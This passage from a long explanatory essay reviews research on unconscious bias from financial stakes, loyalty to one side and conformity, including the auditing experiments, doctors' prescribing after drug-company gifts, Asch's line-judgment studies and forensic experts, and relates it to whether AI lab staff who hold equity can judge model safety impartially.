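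Real auditors are paid by the clients they have relationships with. To separate the effects of the money and the relationship, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their clients on its value, then gave the experimenter an estimate that no client would see. The researchers asked them to be as impartial as they could. An agent earned $3 for coming within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

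The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Estimates varied widely within each group, so a high figure from one seller's agent would not show that her role had influenced her.

Most people in the earlier research on introspection denied being influenced, but these agents admitted it. Asked to rate from 0 to 10 how much their role had biased their private estimate, they gave an average of 4.6. But they underestimated the size of the effect. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, yet those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Sellers' agents admitted to an increase of $0.89 million, less than a third of the gap between their estimates and the professors'. An executive who says her shares probably affect her a little, and that she has allowed for it, may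 be sincere and still have allowed for too little.

The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. They could bet on their estimates, doubling the payment if they came within $1.5 million and losing it otherwise. Accurate agents were no more likely to bet than inaccurate ones. When Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents took the bet, but only 25% of the estimates were close enough to win.

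The results on pay complicate the case against equity. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others earned more if their client got a better price, or could receive up to $10 of future business from the client. Moore and colleagues had predicted that agents with more to gain would be more biased, but pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even agents on the fixed fee, who gained nothing by favoring their clients, favored them.

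With only 56 agents divided among six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Moore and colleagues also suggest that someone paid to argue a case can easily explain her statements by the payment, and so feels less need to believe them. Their evidence that working for one side biases private judgment is much stronger than their evidence that money adds to the bias, so an employee who sold all her shares could still be biased by working for the lab.

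### Why rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias

A reward gives people a reason to correct a bias, but they also have to know that the bias exists and roughly how large it is. The agents who thought their role had made them $0.13 million less accurate saw little left to correct.

Kunda describes experiments by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on their first impressions, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Finding out afterward, but before giving a judgment, made no difference. Wanting to be accurate seems to help by making people read more carefully, which they cannot do once they have finished reading.

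In the E-Settle experiment, the agents read the file on a client's behalf and advised that client before making their private estimates. Moore and colleagues think the arguments for the client's price were by then the easiest to remember. If so, even agents who tried hard to be impartial would have been working from a one-sided selection of facts. The order of events in the motorcycle case fits this explanation. As Autor puts the hypothesis, it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

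People also need a better method to switch to. Kunda notes that incentives and instructions to be accurate failed in several studies, and argues that they can work only when people know a sounder way of reasoning, recognize it as sounder and can use it at will. Effort alone can make judgment worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant information about that person. Listing the weaknesses in their own case gives people a method, which may be why it worked in the motorcycle case when a cash bonus had not.

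Kunda notes that in the studies where a desire for accuracy did reduce bias, the participants had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another. We can therefore infer little from these studies about someone who wants to be accurate and also wants the model to be released.

A lab executive usually receives equity long before the test results for a particular model arrive. Babcock and colleagues noted a similar problem in real lawsuits, where people in a road accident know from the start which side they are on.

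### From ten dollars to company shares

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers who spent an hour or so on an unfamiliar task with a few dollars at stake. A lab executive may have years of experience and shares worth millions. Larger stakes might produce more bias or make people more careful, and the experiments cannot show which. Pay made no difference in the E-Settle study, which is a reason not to assume that bias grows in proportion to money.

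Experience could help, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that it usually does. To learn this way, a litigant would have to lose repeatedly and then blame her own judgment rather than unfair judges. There is some evidence of bias among professionals outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving judgments of fairness. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own, a choice that can make the same salary look high or low. Autor cautions that the answers may have been strategic and that the study was not an experiment.

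Professionals may also be biased about the rules that govern them. Loewenstein and his colleagues found this bias among financial planners and others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest*. Frontier labs write most of their own safety policies, so a financial stake could influence both the standard they set for a safe model and their judgment of whether a model meets it.

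### Rules written with corruption in mind

In 2004, Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a US Supreme Court case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a longtime friend with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. If people could reasonably think that a justice "can be bought so cheap", he wrote, the nation was in deeper trouble than he had imagined. Scalia was answering an accusation of corruption, but Moore and colleagues point out that the friendship could have influenced him without his being aware of it.

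Many rules on conflicts of interest rest on the assumption that people know when they are putting their own interests first. The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to place their own financial interests above their patients' welfare, which a doctor can obey only if she notices when she is doing so. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the criminal penalties for fraud. The threat of prison may deter an auditor who is considering signing accounts she knows are false, but an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts has no reason to think the threat applies to her.

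In 2003, Jason Dana and George Loewenstein wrote that policies on drug companies' gifts to doctors treated bias as a deliberate choice. In a later paper, *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, Dana argues that a conflict of interest lies in a person's circumstances, which a denial of wrongdoing does not change.

Some accounting researchers reply that the threat of lawsuits gives auditors enough reason to be accurate. Nobody in Moore and colleagues' experiments faced punishment for fraud, so the results do not rule this out. Moore and colleagues answer that the pressures toward bias are usually immediate and certain, because the client is present, whereas punishment is distant and unlikely. They doubt that the two would happen to cancel out. Penalties could still reduce even unintended bias somewhat if they led people to read the evidence more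 carefully from the start.

Moore and colleagues conclude that eliminating partisan allegiances "may be the only way" to eliminate conflicts of interest. That may be true of the conflicts themselves, but the business students who listed the weaknesses in their own case greatly reduced their bias while keeping their stake.

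## What doctors say about gifts and what they prescribe

Most of the experiments on financial stakes involved volunteers with a few dollars to gain, but medicine offers evidence about professionals doing their jobs. Drug companies buy doctors lunch, give them free samples, fly them to conferences and pay them to speak or consult. Researchers have asked doctors whether this affects what they prescribe. They can also see what doctors actually prescribed, because pharmacies and insurers keep records.

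### What doctors report

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed first- and second-year residents (doctors in training) in a university's internal medicine program, and 105 of the 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said that contact with drug companies and their promotions had no effect on what they themselves prescribed, but only 16% thought the same was true of other doctors. Both answers could be accurate if these residents were unusually resistant to marketing. Otherwise, many of them were wrong about either themselves or other doctors, and we can't tell which from the survey.

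The residents judged gifts more by their cost than by their educational value. The typical resident approved of every inexpensive item on the list but only 60% of the expensive ones. Their principles had little effect on what they accepted. All 13 residents who considered conference lunches inappropriate had eaten them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had taken some. Even so, more than two thirds of the residents agreed that it was appropriate for a medical institution to have rules about contact with the industry, though they may not have thought they needed such rules themselves.

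A larger survey found a smaller gap. Deborah Korenstein and her colleagues at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York questioned 590 doctors and trainees, with a 67% response rate, as the medical website KevinMD reported in 2010. Of these, 35.6% said accepting lunches or gifts influenced their own prescribing, and 52.2% said it influenced their colleagues'.

However, when the researchers asked about company marketing, 72.7% of doctors said it did not influence their prescribing, so at most about 27% thought it did. Some doctors apparently accepted that lunches affected them but denied that marketing did, even though a free lunch from a drug company is a form of marketing.

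About 80% of the Mount Sinai doctors considered sponsored hospital lectures instructive, and 68% considered them biased toward the sponsor's product. Like the residents, the doctors were more accepting of less expensive gifts. Just under half approved of a gift worth less than $50, and a quarter approved of a more expensive one, according to I.M. Matters' *Most physicians think free lunches, small gifts OK* (2010). The researchers recruited people at departmental lectures, so the sample may lean toward academic doctors. Some respondents may also have given the answer they thought respectable.

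Free drug samples are a less obvious conflict of interest, because the patient receives the gift. Morgan, Dana and colleagues asked obstetrician-gynecologists about several kinds of gift in *Interactions of doctors with the pharmaceutical industry* (2006). Samples were both the gift the doctors most often approved of and the one they most often thought influenced prescribing. About one in three of the 217 respondents said samples had this effect, and they thought other doctors were more easily swayed than they were, according to American Medical News' *Drawing an ethical line* (2006). According to Relias Media's *'Free samples from pharmas may bias others, not me'*, the researchers suggested that doctors tolerate the influence because, of all the gifts, samples help the patient most directly and the doctor least tangibly.

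Free samples can lead doctors away from the drug they think is best. *Pharmaceutical marketing*, a review of research on samples, describes a survey in which 154 family and general physicians chose treatments for hypothetical patients with a urinary tract infection, high blood pressure or depression, given a list of available samples for each case. Among doctors who gave out samples, between 49% and 95%, depending on the case, were willing to give one that was not their preferred drug. These doctors knew they were not giving their first choice, and a free second choice may well be better for a patient who cannot afford the first. But the company had still changed the treatment by choosing which samples to supply.

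Nurses who prescribe drugs also see more drug company influence on others than on themselves. *Interactions between Non-Physician Clinicians and Industry*, a systematic review, describes a 2009 survey of 84 nurse practitioners in the United States. Five (6%) thought drug company representatives influenced them, 18 (21%) thought representatives influenced other advanced practice nurses, and 20 (24%) thought physicians were more influenced than nurse practitioners.

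One group of doctors became warier of drug marketing in some ways and more trusting in others. Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues surveyed US medical students and residents in 2011. In 2024, they contacted 901 of the respondents again and matched 291 replies to the earlier answers, as Mooney, Austad and colleagues (2025) report in *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion*. The share who strongly agreed that marketing threatens trust in medicine rose from 5.6% to 14.5%, but the share who believed physicians can get useful information from marketing also rose, from 66.3% to 76.9%. Their views on whether contact with sales representatives creates unconscious bias did not change. About 47% reported receiving gifts in 2024, compared with 44% in 2011.

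These questions were about doctors in general. Eric Campbell, one of the researchers, told Shaw that doctors "usually say no" when asked whether a gift would influence them personally (*Promoting Drugs to Doctors*, 2026).

### Free trips and hospital drug use

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, compared such expectations with what doctors prescribed afterward. Drug companies had offered doctors all-expenses-paid trips to company symposia at vacation spots in the southern United States. The researchers interviewed ten invited doctors for each of two symposia. Most of the doctors who went believed such a trip would not change their prescribing.

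Each symposium was about a different drug. Both drugs were intravenous and only for hospital patients, so the researchers could use the pharmacy's inventory reports to track their use for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use rose from 81 units to 272 for one drug and from 34 to 87 for the other.

Unlike a comparison with doctors who stayed home, a before-and-after comparison accounts for guests who had always liked the drug, because the pharmacy's records would show heavy use before the trip as well. But something else at the time, such as a favorable clinical trial, might also have raised use. Orlowski and Wateska therefore compared the changes with national figures for major medical centers and hospitals with more than 500 beds over the same period. The changes differed significantly from the national pattern, so a nationwide trend does not explain them, though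 a local cause, such as the arrival of a new specialist, still could.

The inventory reports covered total use, so they cannot show which doctors changed their prescribing. A guest who expected no effect may have been right about himself. As a group, though, the guests predicted drug use poorly. They also heard about the drug during the trip, and some may have come home with good medical reasons to use it. The researchers counted units of the drug but did not assess whether patients needed it.

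### Single meals

Since 2013, US law has required drug companies to report their payments to doctors, including small gifts, in a public database called Open Payments. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) combined these reports with prescriptions under Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The analysis covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of these payments and were worth less than $20 on average.

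The researchers calculated how often doctors prescribed each promoted drug instead of others of the same type, adjusting for differences such as specialty and overall prescribing volume. They divided the number of prescriptions for the promoted drug by the number for its alternatives to get the odds. An odds ratio of 2 means that these odds were twice as high among doctors who had received a meal as among those who hadn't. For a single meal, the ratio was 1.18 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 for olmesartan and 1.70 for nebivolol (both for high blood pressure), and 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

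The last figure, an odds ratio of 2.18 for desvenlafaxine, corresponds to a small absolute increase because doctors rarely prescribed the drug. It made up 0.6% of prescriptions for its type of antidepressant. A doctor who would otherwise choose it 6 times in 1,000 would choose it about 13 times in 1,000. For rosuvastatin, which started with a larger share, the same calculation gives an increase from 88 prescriptions in 1,000 to about 102.

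DeJong and colleagues described their finding as an association and did not claim that meals caused the prescriptions. They did not follow doctors over time, and a sales representative has good reason to take lunch to a doctor who already likes the drug. The dates add to this concern, because the meals took place between August and December 2013 while the prescriptions came from the whole of that year, so doctors had written many of them before the meal. Fortune (2016) reported that PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, accused the researchers of cherry-picking a subset of medicines.

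Lieb and Scheurich (2014) had a similar difficulty in *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry* when they compared medical practices in Bavaria. Practices that sales representatives visited at least two or three times a week wrote an average of 11,308 prescriptions in a year, compared with 8,912 at the others. But when the researchers divided by the number of patients, the difference was no longer significant. Representatives may prefer to visit large practices.

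Following doctors over time removes some of these problems but not all, because a doctor's interest in a drug can grow before any gift arrives. A Cato Institute article argues that doctors who attend sales presentations may already want to change what they prescribe, in which case a change afterward is unsurprising and no cause for concern.

### Following the same doctors over time

Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, dealt with this objection more thoroughly. They studied three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, whose makers paid US doctors $103 million in money, meals and other benefits from 2014 to 2016. Using a 40% sample of Medicare drug claims, they counted how many patients each primary care doctor and cardiologist treated with each drug in every quarter of those years.

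The researchers compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times. If a cardiologist has always preferred Xarelto, that preference exists both before and after a payment, so it cancels out. They also subtracted the changes among all doctors of the same specialty in the same quarter, because use of the new drugs was growing everywhere.

Food was by far the most common gift, with a median value of $13. Each quarter in which a doctor received food increased the number of patients on the promoted drug by 0.06 per quarter, or 5% of the average for these doctors. Fees for speaking and consulting averaged more than $2,200 each and went to fewer than 1% of doctors. Each quarter with such a fee added 0.37 patients per quarter, or 6% of these doctors' much higher average. Agha and Zeltzer note that Carey and colleagues, who used a similar method, found a 4% increase for each payment.

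Agha and Zeltzer also cite a study by Grennan and colleagues, which estimated that payments increased statin prescribing by 73%. The study used differences between hospitals that did and did not ban promotional meals. Agha and Zeltzer think this estimate is larger than their own mainly because it captures the whole relationship between a doctor and a company, whereas theirs measures one payment at a time.

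Agha and Zeltzer found that doctors were already prescribing more of a drug before they received their first payment for it, much as the Cato Institute's objection would predict. The researchers therefore estimated each group's earlier trend and found that prescribing grew faster than that trend after the payment. This result depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, and it could be misleading if a company was good at identifying doctors who were about to prescribe much more of the drug anyway.

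For this reason, their evidence about the paid doctors' colleagues, whom the company had not chosen for a fee, is more convincing. Each colleague had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients as the paid doctor in 2013, before the study period began. After a fee, each colleague's use of the drug rose by about 2%. Since a paid doctor had more than 60 such colleagues on average, their combined increase was larger than the increase in the paid doctor's own prescribing.

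A fee had a stronger effect on colleagues who shared more patients with the paid doctor, which suggests that they learned from seeing what that doctor prescribed. They do not seem to have been seeking fees of their own, because primary care doctors and cardiologists responded about equally to a colleague's fee, though only 0.1% of primary care doctors received one, compared with 4% of cardiologists. A family doctor with a paid colleague could truthfully say that she had never taken a fee, even though a drug company's money had changed her prescribing.

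Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds increased prescriptions for the new blood thinners by 23% over three years, with about a quarter of the increase among the paid doctors' colleagues. A systematic review of 36 studies also found a consistent link between payments and prescribing, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). The reviewers considered the link probably causal because prescribing rose after payments and rose more with larger or more frequent ones. Both patterns could also appear if companies bought more and more meals for the doctors already keenest on their drugs, though that would less easily explain the effect on colleagues.

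None of the prescribing studies described here assigned gifts at random, whereas Babcock and her colleagues did randomly assign sides in the motorcycle case. The evidence that gifts affect prescribing comes from several imperfect methods, whose estimates of the effect have the same direction but differ considerably in size.

### Whether prescribing got worse

A doctor who prescribes differently after a free lunch may be prescribing better. The new blood thinners cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin, but they don't require regular blood tests and have fewer interactions with other medicines. Agha and Zeltzer also cite research showing that only about half of the patients who should receive a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, get one. More prescribing could therefore prevent strokes.

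Drug companies argue that their sales visits educate doctors. If so, visits should bring prescribing closer to medical guidelines. Blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, so Agha and Zeltzer looked separately at atrial fibrillation patients with high and low bleeding risk. After food payments, doctors prescribed blood thinners to 1.7% more patients in both groups. A second test, based on which patients stood to benefit most, also showed no improvement in how well doctors followed the guidelines.

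Agha and Zeltzer conclude that payments may lead to low-value prescribing in some cases. They do not claim that patients were worse off overall. Insurance claims omit some facts a doctor would consider, and following a guideline is only a rough measure of good care. The Cato Institute also complains that researchers have mostly studied promotion where it could only do harm. That complaint does not apply to Agha and Zeltzer, who studied drugs whose promotion could do good by reaching untreated patients. Perhaps it did, but the doctors did not become more selective about whom they treated.

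Evidence on other drugs is less favorable to the companies. Lieb and Scheurich cite a 2010 systematic review by Spurling and colleagues, who found that contact with drug companies was generally associated with more frequent prescribing, higher spending and lower prescribing quality, with a few exceptions.

Agha and Zeltzer doubt that a $13 lunch works as a bribe, and think the conversation that comes with it informs or persuades the doctor. So a doctor who insists that a free lunch could not buy her opinion may be right about that. She might say she changed her prescribing because of what she learned, and she could give medical reasons for it. But she learned it from a salesperson, and the results for patients at high risk of bleeding suggest that doctors gained more enthusiasm for the drug than knowledge of when to use it.

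### Doctors' answers beside their own records

Lieb and Scheurich studied both the opinions and the prescribing of the same doctors, whereas most surveys of opinions and most studies of prescribing involve different people. They emailed 1,386 doctors in Bavaria and matched the answers of the 160 who completed a questionnaire to a year of each doctor's prescribing data from the regional association of insurance physicians.

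Sixty-six of the doctors said that sales representatives influenced their prescribing occasionally or frequently, and 91 said that this happened rarely or never. Both groups spent an average of €36.30 per patient on off-patent brand-name drugs, which patients could have had as cheaper generics. If doctors could judge this influence well, one might expect the first group to prescribe more brand-name drugs. No difference between the groups on other measures met the strict statistical standard that the researchers had adopted because they were making many comparisons. However, the doctors who admitted to influence prescribed about 16% more daily doses of patented brand-name drugs per patient, a difference that would have met the usual standard.

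Two other answers predicted prescribing better. Where a generic was available, it accounted for 83% of spending by doctors who never attended industry-sponsored courses, compared with 76% among those who did. Doctors who thought sales representatives usually gave them accurate information also used fewer generics than doctors who trusted them less (76% against 81%). But the trusting doctors were not significantly more likely to say that representatives influenced them.

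This is the most direct comparison of self-reports and behavior among these studies, but also one of the weakest. Only 11.5% of the doctors replied, and with 160 people the researchers could easily have missed a real link between self-rated influence and prescribing. Doctors who distrust the industry probably avoid its courses and prefer generics anyway. Some doctors who prescribe many brand-name drugs may have preferred them before they met a salesperson, and could be right that nobody influenced them. The result gives no reason to rely on doctors' estimates of influence, but it does not show that they are worthless.

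The effect in the American data is so small that doctors might find it hard to judge. Agha and Zeltzer's figure of 0.06 patients comes from a partial sample. Their rough method of scaling it up to all of a doctor's patients gives about a third of a patient per quarter. No doctor could detect so small a change by introspection, and she would struggle to find it even in her own records. Researchers could see it only by combining data on many thousands of doctors, most of whom could have denied it in good faith.

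### From lunches to equity

An executive at a frontier lab may have more reason for bias than a doctor who accepts a free lunch, since her shares can be worth far more if the lab succeeds. But the research on doctors does not show how influence grows with the amount of money. In Agha and Zeltzer's data, the average fee was more than fifty times as large as the average food payment, yet fees and food increased prescribing by similar percentages. In numbers of patients, the effect of a fee was about six times as large, partly because the doctors who received fees already prescribed much more of the drug.

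Campbell suggests that small gifts can influence people more than large ones, because people are less on their guard. DeJong and colleagues found that doctors who had received meals costing more than $20 prescribed more, which fits poorly with this idea, although their method cannot settle the question.

Equity also works differently from a gift. Researchers have trouble separating the effect of a drug company's lunch from the effect of the sales pitch that comes with it. Shares involve no pitch, but they give their owner a continuing interest in the company's success, which a free lunch does not. The closest medical parallel is the small group of doctors who were paid repeatedly for speaking and consulting, and who received an average of $38,261 for a drug over three years. Agha and Zeltzer point out that these doctors may have prescribed the drug partly to keep the relationship going.

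A lab's safety staff have another defense that doctors lack. The lab hires them to look for problems, and a researcher who discovers that a model can deceive its testers may gain more professional credit than one who finds nothing. The agents in the E-Settle experiment favored the side they worked for even when they had no money at stake, so a job finding dangers might push a reviewer toward caution. That would make a safety team's judgments a more trustworthy check on commercial pressure, though not necessarily an unbiased one. It is less reassuring about the chief executive, who has to weigh the team's findings against the company's other goals.

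Labs also lack the records that made the research on doctors possible. Thousands of doctors choose between the same few drugs every day, and researchers can compare the choices of those who have accepted gifts with the choices of those who haven't. A lab makes far fewer release decisions, each about a different model. If everyone who makes those decisions holds equity, researchers have no group without equity to compare them with.

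## How colleagues and loyalty change judgment

Colleagues who want a frontier lab's models released could change an employee's judgment even if she owned no shares in the lab. Their opinions are evidence, so she may reasonably move toward them. She may also agree with them because she wants to belong or has become loyal to the lab.

She could easily miss all of this. Adopting a well-informed colleague's view feels like learning something, and often it is. Reluctance to disagree can feel like doubt about her own opinion. Loyalty may affect which facts seem important to her, and she can then reason from them in good faith.

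### Judging lines in a group

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a male college student among six to eight others and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were all working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, and the student heard nearly all of their answers before his turn. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in this experiment gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and a few did on almost every trial.

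Asch interviewed each student afterward. Some of those who had gone along with the group had quickly decided that they were wrong and everyone else was right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the results, or had taken the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but still gave the same answer. Those who yielded often knew that the group was affecting their answers, but all of them underestimated how often they had yielded. The agents who valued E-Settle made a similar mistake when they admitted to a bias but thought it was small.

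The students also underestimated how much an ally helped them. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. They felt warmly toward this partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence. In another version, the partner joined the majority after six trials, and students then made about as many errors as those who never had a partner. A dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's still reduced students' errors, to 9%.

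Later studies have found the same effect. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with students and others recruited on the University of Bern's campus and found an error rate of 33%. They cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%.

Franzen and Mader also paid some participants for correct answers, which lowered the error rate to 25%. But in Baron and colleagues' study of eyewitness judgments, which Franzen and Mader describe, a reward for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on difficult ones. The study had only 90 participants, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has good reason to copy other people.

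Matters of opinion may have no correct answer for people to rely on when others disagree with them. In an early experiment by Crutchfield, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw that others apparently agreed. The answers were anonymous, so fear of looking foolish is a less likely explanation than it was for Asch's students.

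### What neighbors do

Social influence is harder to notice when nobody is applying pressure than when a room full of people contradicts you, as happened to Asch's students. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, asked 810 Californians how important various reasons were in their decisions to save energy. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated protecting the environment highest (3.41 on average) and the fact that many other people were trying to save energy lowest (2.93).

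The researchers also asked people what they believed about saving energy and how often they tried to do it. People who thought their neighbors often saved energy tended to report doing so themselves (a correlation of 0.45). Beliefs about how much saving energy would help the environment or save money were almost unrelated to how often people reported trying (0.06 and 0.03). The 0.45 correlation alone does not show that neighbors have any influence, because people who save energy may assume that others do too.

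The researchers tested this influence directly by hanging messages on doors in San Marcos, California. All the messages suggested ways to save energy, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. Some households, chosen at random, also learned what share of local residents already did this (77% for fans). Other households read about saving money, protecting the environment or being socially responsible, and the rest got only the suggestion.

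Over the following weeks, households that had read about their neighbors used an average of 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 14.17 in the other groups, adjusted for earlier use. Yet when interviewers asked residents how much their message had motivated them, this group gave the lowest rating, 1.76 out of 4. Residents who had read about the environment rated theirs 2.07.

The experiment had usable meter readings from only 46 households that received the message about neighbors, and a month later the difference in electricity use was no longer statistically significant. The difference in ratings was also clear only in comparison with the environmental message. Despite these limits, the ratings poorly predicted which message worked. Nolan and colleagues think people answered from a general idea of what ought to motivate someone, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued three decades earlier.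 A resident who switched off the air conditioning could cite a lower bill and a cleaner environment, and both would be real benefits.

### Seeing conformity in other people

In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) asked 44 Princeton students to vote on 18 proposals about university life. With each proposal, the students read whether a panel of fellow undergraduates supported it. The researchers had invented the panel's positions and varied them at random, so students who ignored the panel would have agreed with it on about 9 proposals. The actual students agreed with the panel on an average of 10.55 proposals.

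Each student then saw their own votes beside the panel's, followed by the votes of another participant who had agreed with the panel equally often. The researchers had invented this participant and made the voting record by shuffling the student's own agreements and disagreements. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 and its influence on the other participant at 3.61. They said they had judged themselves mainly by what they remembered thinking about the proposals, but had judged the other participant about equally by that person's votes and presumed thoughts.

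The panel had changed only one or two votes per student on average, so some students were probably right that it had not influenced them. They also knew their own reasons for each vote and could only guess at the other person's. The researchers therefore ran another experiment at Stanford in which observers could read the voters' reasons. Voters wrote down every thought they had while considering three political proposals, each labeled with the party that supported it. The researchers chose issues on which neither party had an obvious position. Voters sided with their own party on an average of 2.38 of the three proposals and rated the party's influence on them at 3.97 out of 7. Observers who had read the voters' thoughts rated that influence at 4.84.

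Wanting to seem independent explains part of the gap between how people see themselves and others, but probably not all of it. Pronin and colleagues asked 40 Princeton students who owned iPods, then a fashionable music player, how much social influence had affected their purchase. The students thought it had affected them less than it affected the average Princeton student, even when the questionnaire described it as a good thing. Plowman (2025) objects in *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?* that 40 students at one prestigious university are a narrow basis for conclusions about people in general.

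Experiments using other methods support the same conclusion. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a group to judge how far a point of light moved. Their estimates converged, but according to Pronin and colleagues, most of those who conformed said they had made up their minds before hearing anyone else. In a 2003 study by Cohen, people's support for various policies depended heavily on what they thought their party's position was. They denied this about themselves but accepted that it would be true of the average Democrat or Republican.

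### Working for one side

In American courts, each side can hire its own psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is, and opposing experts often give the same person different scores. This may be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. To test whether being hired by one side also changes an expert's judgment, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their files. They gave all the experts the same files but told some, chosen at random, that they were working for the prosecution and the rest that they were working for the defense.

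The experts had recently trained in two standard tests. One was a psychopathy checklist, scored out of 40, on which they had to judge, for instance, whether an offender was superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, requires less judgment. Before starting, each expert spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who described the work from his side's point of view. The lawyer might say, for example, that not every sex offender is at high risk of offending again.

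Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave psychopathy scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. Across all pairings of a prosecution expert with a defense expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The differences on the Static-99R were smaller, and RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reported that they were statistically significant in only one case.

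Individual scores varied so much that nobody could have identified a biased expert from them. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defense's from about 17 to 34. The researchers also looked for traits that predicted which experts were susceptible, such as inexperience or a harsh attitude toward sex offenders, and found none.

Experts in public institutions thought private practitioners were susceptible, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected the experienced. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. In other surveys, forensic evaluators suggested willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*.

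Murrie's experiment does not separate loyalty from money. The experts all earned the same fee, but the lawyer hinted at more paid work if things went well, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, so an expert might have wanted to please a future client. In the study by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee had no such reason to favor their clients but did so anyway, which suggests that taking a side can be enough to bias judgment. Murrie's experiment also had no neutral group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both.

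Researchers have not always reproduced the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as experts in an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. They told each participant that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but participants working for the defense put somewhat more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Otzipka and Volbert also cite two earlier studies that used the same letters from opposing sides to create loyalty, which worked in only one of them.

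Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to list the evidence in a table and mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations. The table made no significant difference to their ratings or to which evidence they emphasized. Loyalty may already have influenced what they considered worth listing.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. He argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure can want agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for consent and stop looking for alternatives. One of his main examples was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

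Janis's theory is well known but not well supported. He chose his cases knowing they had ended in failure, which made it easy to find faults in the discussions that led to them. Later tests gave little support to his central claim that closeness makes a group vulnerable. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, close-knit teams did no worse than teams of strangers, but teams whose leader announced a preference at the start proposed fewer solutions. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied historical accounts of political decisions and found that poor procedures went along with the symptoms Janis had described, but closeness did not. Friendship among colleagues is therefore weak evidence that they decide badly.

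### Lab staff and their critics

In an online discussion about whether lab staff should hold equity, an Anthropic employee wrote that people's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does. The employee thought even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times the effect of equity. No study described here compares the two influences at an AI lab. Moore and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support, since taking a side had a clearer effect in it than pay did.

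A critic replied that staff should still refuse equity, and should also have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people they spend most time with. The critic is right that a large bias is no reason to ignore a smaller one, although refusing equity has costs that a plan does not.

The critic added that the same concern applies to people pessimistic about AI. Critics of labs have friends and colleagues too, and someone known for calling a lab reckless may find it awkward to tell them that its latest model looks safe. But the critic thought it reasonable to expect more of people whose company's product might destroy the world.

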